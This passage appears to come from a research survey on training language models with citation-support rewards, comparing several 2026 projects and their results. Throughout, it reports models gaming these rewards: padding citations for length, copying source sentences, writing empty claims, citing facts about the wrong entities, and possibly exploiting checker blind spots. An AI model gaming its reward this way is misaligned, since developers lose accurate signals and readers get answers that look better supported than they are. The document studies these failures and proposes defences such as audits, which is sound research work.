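If the two probabilities are 60% and 5%, the reward is ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. For a fact the model can already state without the source, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the probabilities might be 60% and 55%, and the reward falls below 0.1. So this reward measures whether the source influenced the sentence, which an ordinary support check can't do.

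This method can also score citations wrongly. A model that misreads a passage is likely to assign a high probability to its misreading and reward the citation. And if two passages state the same fact, removing one changes little, so a good citation to either can score poorly.

Chuang and colleagues left the answers unchanged and had an 8-billion-parameter model propose up to ten sets of citations for each sentence. They then used documents and questions from 2,000 examples to train the model to prefer the sets with the highest reward. Average F1 on five test sets rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the model also picked the best of several sets while answering. The answers' correctness hardly changed.

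The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to favor length over support. On one test set, training on them directly made the model cite much more text, and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. When Chuang and colleagues padded the losing citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer predicted the winner, precision rose to 82.3%.

### Rewards for research agents

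*DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* combine a citation reward with rubrics, which list criteria for what a good report on the question should cover. In *DR Tulu*, a language model keeps adding criteria during training after reading the agent's latest reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* first collects documents on a topic, then uses them to write the question and about seven criteria.

Both projects trained an 8-billion-parameter agent. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports these citation scores on a test of scientific literature reviews:

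| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DEEPRUBRIC before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DEEPRUBRIC after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 77.4 | 43.1 |

These large gains put two small open models ahead of OpenAI's agent on this measure. The citation reward's contribution is less clear, because *DEEPRUBRIC* tested several versions of its rubrics but kept the citation reward in all of them. DR Tulu's last 900 steps raised its rubric score from 84.8 to 89.6 while both citation scores slipped, so the parts of a combined reward can conflict.

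Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tied support to correctness. They trained agents on puzzles with a known answer and several intermediate facts to find. An AI judge checks whether the agent names the people, places or things involved, whether its cited pages support each fact, and whether the facts connect to the final answer. The reward is

correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × support)

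where "correct" is 1 or 0, and support is measured relative to the best of several attempts at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations.

On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the combined reward raised the larger agent's accuracy to 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for a reward based on correctness alone. On a subset of the questions, the correctness-only reward also weakened the evidence, lowering the average number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3 out of about ten, while the combined reward raised it to 6.6.

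When Zhang and colleagues removed the multiplication and rewarded support even if the final answer was wrong, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

Some other 2026 rewards check much less. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes giving zero reward to responses with fabricated citations, but this doesn't penalize citing real pages that don't support the claim. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper that a published author cited. The model must choose an indexed paper, so it can't invent one, but human authors sometimes cite the wrong work, as the history of the copying-machine study shows. *O-Researcher* (2026) rewards judged quality, tool use and formatting, and lists no term for support.

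People have played only a small part in testing the main designs:

| | What scored the trained model | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly the measures used in training | Citation errors in 30 answers |
| Chuang and colleagues | GPT-4o | No known human ratings |
| *DR Tulu* | AI judges | The scoring criteria, which people wrote or verified |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | AI judges | The same kind of criteria |
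| Zhang and colleagues | AI judges | The training judge's verdicts on 164 facts, 95.1% of them right |
| Pham and colleagues | Checkers and AI judges not used in training | Whether the model's own sentences had support |

Only Pham and colleagues are known to have used human annotators to confirm that training reduced unsupported statements. None of these studies is known to have tested whether readers approve of the better-supported answers.

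### Copying and empty sentences

Pham and colleagues used the plainest possible support reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the supplied passages. Copied sentences almost always pass. In one collection with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If a model copies a share *k* of its sentences, the expected reward is

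87.8% + k × (98.1% − 87.8%)

A model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying all of them raises its score from about 92% to 98% without getting better at writing supported sentences.

Training found this shortcut quickly. These are results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on one set of questions:

| | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
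|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. So there is direct evidence of the model making only easy claims, as well as of copying. Each penalty stopped one behavior but led the model to another.

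Pham and colleagues' remedy gives a sentence credit only if it isn't copied, says more than the question does, and is supported by the passages. Training also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that a copied sentence doesn't get credit for a good one beside it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method lowered the rate of unsupported statements among the sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as those from before training, so a developer who looked only at overall preference would have seen little reason to adopt the method.

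*DR Tulu* also treats copying as a way to game citation precision, and penalizes it with changing rubrics. These are more flexible than a fixed rule, but they depend on a language model to detect the copying.

When Zhang and colleagues stopped checking that facts connected to the answer, the agent learned to game the reward in another way, by collecting well-supported facts about the wrong people or things. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. They also limited the judge to 20 cited pages, so an agent couldn't earn a high reward by citing everything it had found.

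### Weak sources, missing evidence and checker errors

A model could also choose poor sources that happen to agree with it, though for now this is only a possibility. Pham and colleagues supplied the passages, so their models did not choose their sources. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s agent searched only Wikipedia and scientific papers during training, then used the open web in the tests. It therefore had no chance in training to learn that a marketing blog can support a claim as well as a medical journal can, or to learn to avoid the blog.

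A model trained on support rewards might also learn to omit contrary evidence, though this hasn't been tested. Most of these rewards score each claim separately, so an answer that cites one favorable study and ignores five unfavorable ones can get full marks. Rubrics may help. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s instructions for collecting documents include searches for alternatives, risks and failures, and quantitative evidence, and some of that material can end up in the rubric's criteria.

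A third route is through the checker's mistakes. Naboulsi points out that checking whether a reference exists requires searching the published literature, which nobody can do inside a closed environment. Judging whether the reference supports a claim is harder still. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, an automatic checker choosing among six verdicts agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

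Even a fairly low error rate can matter when training tries many wordings, just as picking the best of 64 drafts can bring out a rare flaw. In the audit of medical Overviews, HallOumi wrongly accepted about 9% of unsupported claims. If a checker has a 9% error rate and its errors are independent, at least one of eight versions of an unsupported claim will pass about 53% of the time, and training would then reinforce that version. Real errors are probably not independent, since a checker that rejects one wording will often reject a similar one. But if the checker consistently accepts a certain kind of unsupported claim, the problem is worse, because the model can learn to exploit that error every time.

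*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds such a blind spot into a toy task. A language model must turn six digits into six pairs, but the program that gives the reward checks only the last pair. A random guess gets that pair right one time in four and the whole answer right one time in 4,096. An answer with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

There is little evidence that models trained to cite sources learn to fool the checker with unsupported claims. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, even the training methods that led models to take shortcuts typically lowered the rate of unsupported statements among the models' own sentences, as measured by a judge not used in training. Copying and saying less were apparently easier than fooling the checker. Stronger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

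### What support leaves out

Even with a perfect checker, answers would be only as accurate as the pages they cite. If 10% of the statements a model takes from its sources are wrong, 10% of its statements will be wrong even though all of them are supported. The model might also drop true claims it can't find a source for. GopherCite, which had to quote a source, was less truthful about popular misconceptions than the model it came from.

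Training can improve support without making answers much more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' results on expert questions, training raised the share of sentences with support from 51.3% to 66.1%, but an automatic factuality score barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. Support and accuracy were also unrelated in the audit of medical Overviews.

Developers can add rewards for what support leaves out, though each has its own weakness:

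- A reward for source quality would make the marketing blog less attractive. None of the published formulas above includes one. It would have to multiply the support score, since a model could otherwise collect points for citing famous journals that don't contain the claim.
- A reward for completeness makes short, safe answers less profitable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward that includes detail and relevance for this reason. Lists of expected facts do the same job, but someone has to decide what belongs on them.
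- A reward for correctness addresses truth directly, as in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. It needs questions with known answers, which most research questions don't have.

*DEEPRUBRIC* tested its rubrics, which were written from documents, by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. The original failed to score higher than the altered version in 46 cases, compared with 99 for rubrics written from the question and a web search. The documents improved error detection, but they also set the standard of truth. The Wikipedia copy dates from December 2018, so a report could lose points for including newer, correct information.

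### Random human audits

People could check a small random sample of citations and impose a heavy penalty for each bad one. No published experiment is known to have trained a model on cited answers this way, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. With the break-even rate worked out for raters, an audit of a share *q* of citations makes unsupported ones unprofitable if the penalty exceeds

gain × (1 − q) / q

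For a gain of 8 points, the penalty must exceed 72 points if auditors check 10% of citations, 152 points if they check 5%, and 792 points if they check 1%. If auditors catch only half of the bad citations they check, each penalty must be roughly twice as large.

Auditing a sample of citations costs much less than checking them all by hand. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s agent wrote 71,680 reports during reinforcement learning. If each report had 30 citations and a person needed two minutes to check each citation, a full check would take 71,680 hours and cost about $1.8 million at $25 an hour. A 1% audit would cost about $18,000, but that is still ten times the project's whole training budget of about $1,700 with an automatic checker.

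Heavy penalties may also fail because a common training method limits their effect. Many of these projects use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and measures each score in standard deviations from the group's average. With eight answers, a single outlier can be at most √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations below the average, so a penalty of 8,000 points has almost the same effect as one of 800. If an unsupported answer normally scores half a standard deviation above average, auditors would have to catch about 16% of such answers (0.5 / 3.1) to cancel the advantage of citing badly, which would make auditing expensive.

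Human audits are probably better used to measure and correct the automatic checker. Auditing 400 citations that the checker had approved would take about 13 hours and cost $333. If 36 were unsupported, the developer would know that roughly 6 to 12% of all approved citations were unsupported, and could use those 36 to improve the checker. The developer would have to repeat the audit during training, because the error rate can rise as the model learns which mistakes the checker misses.
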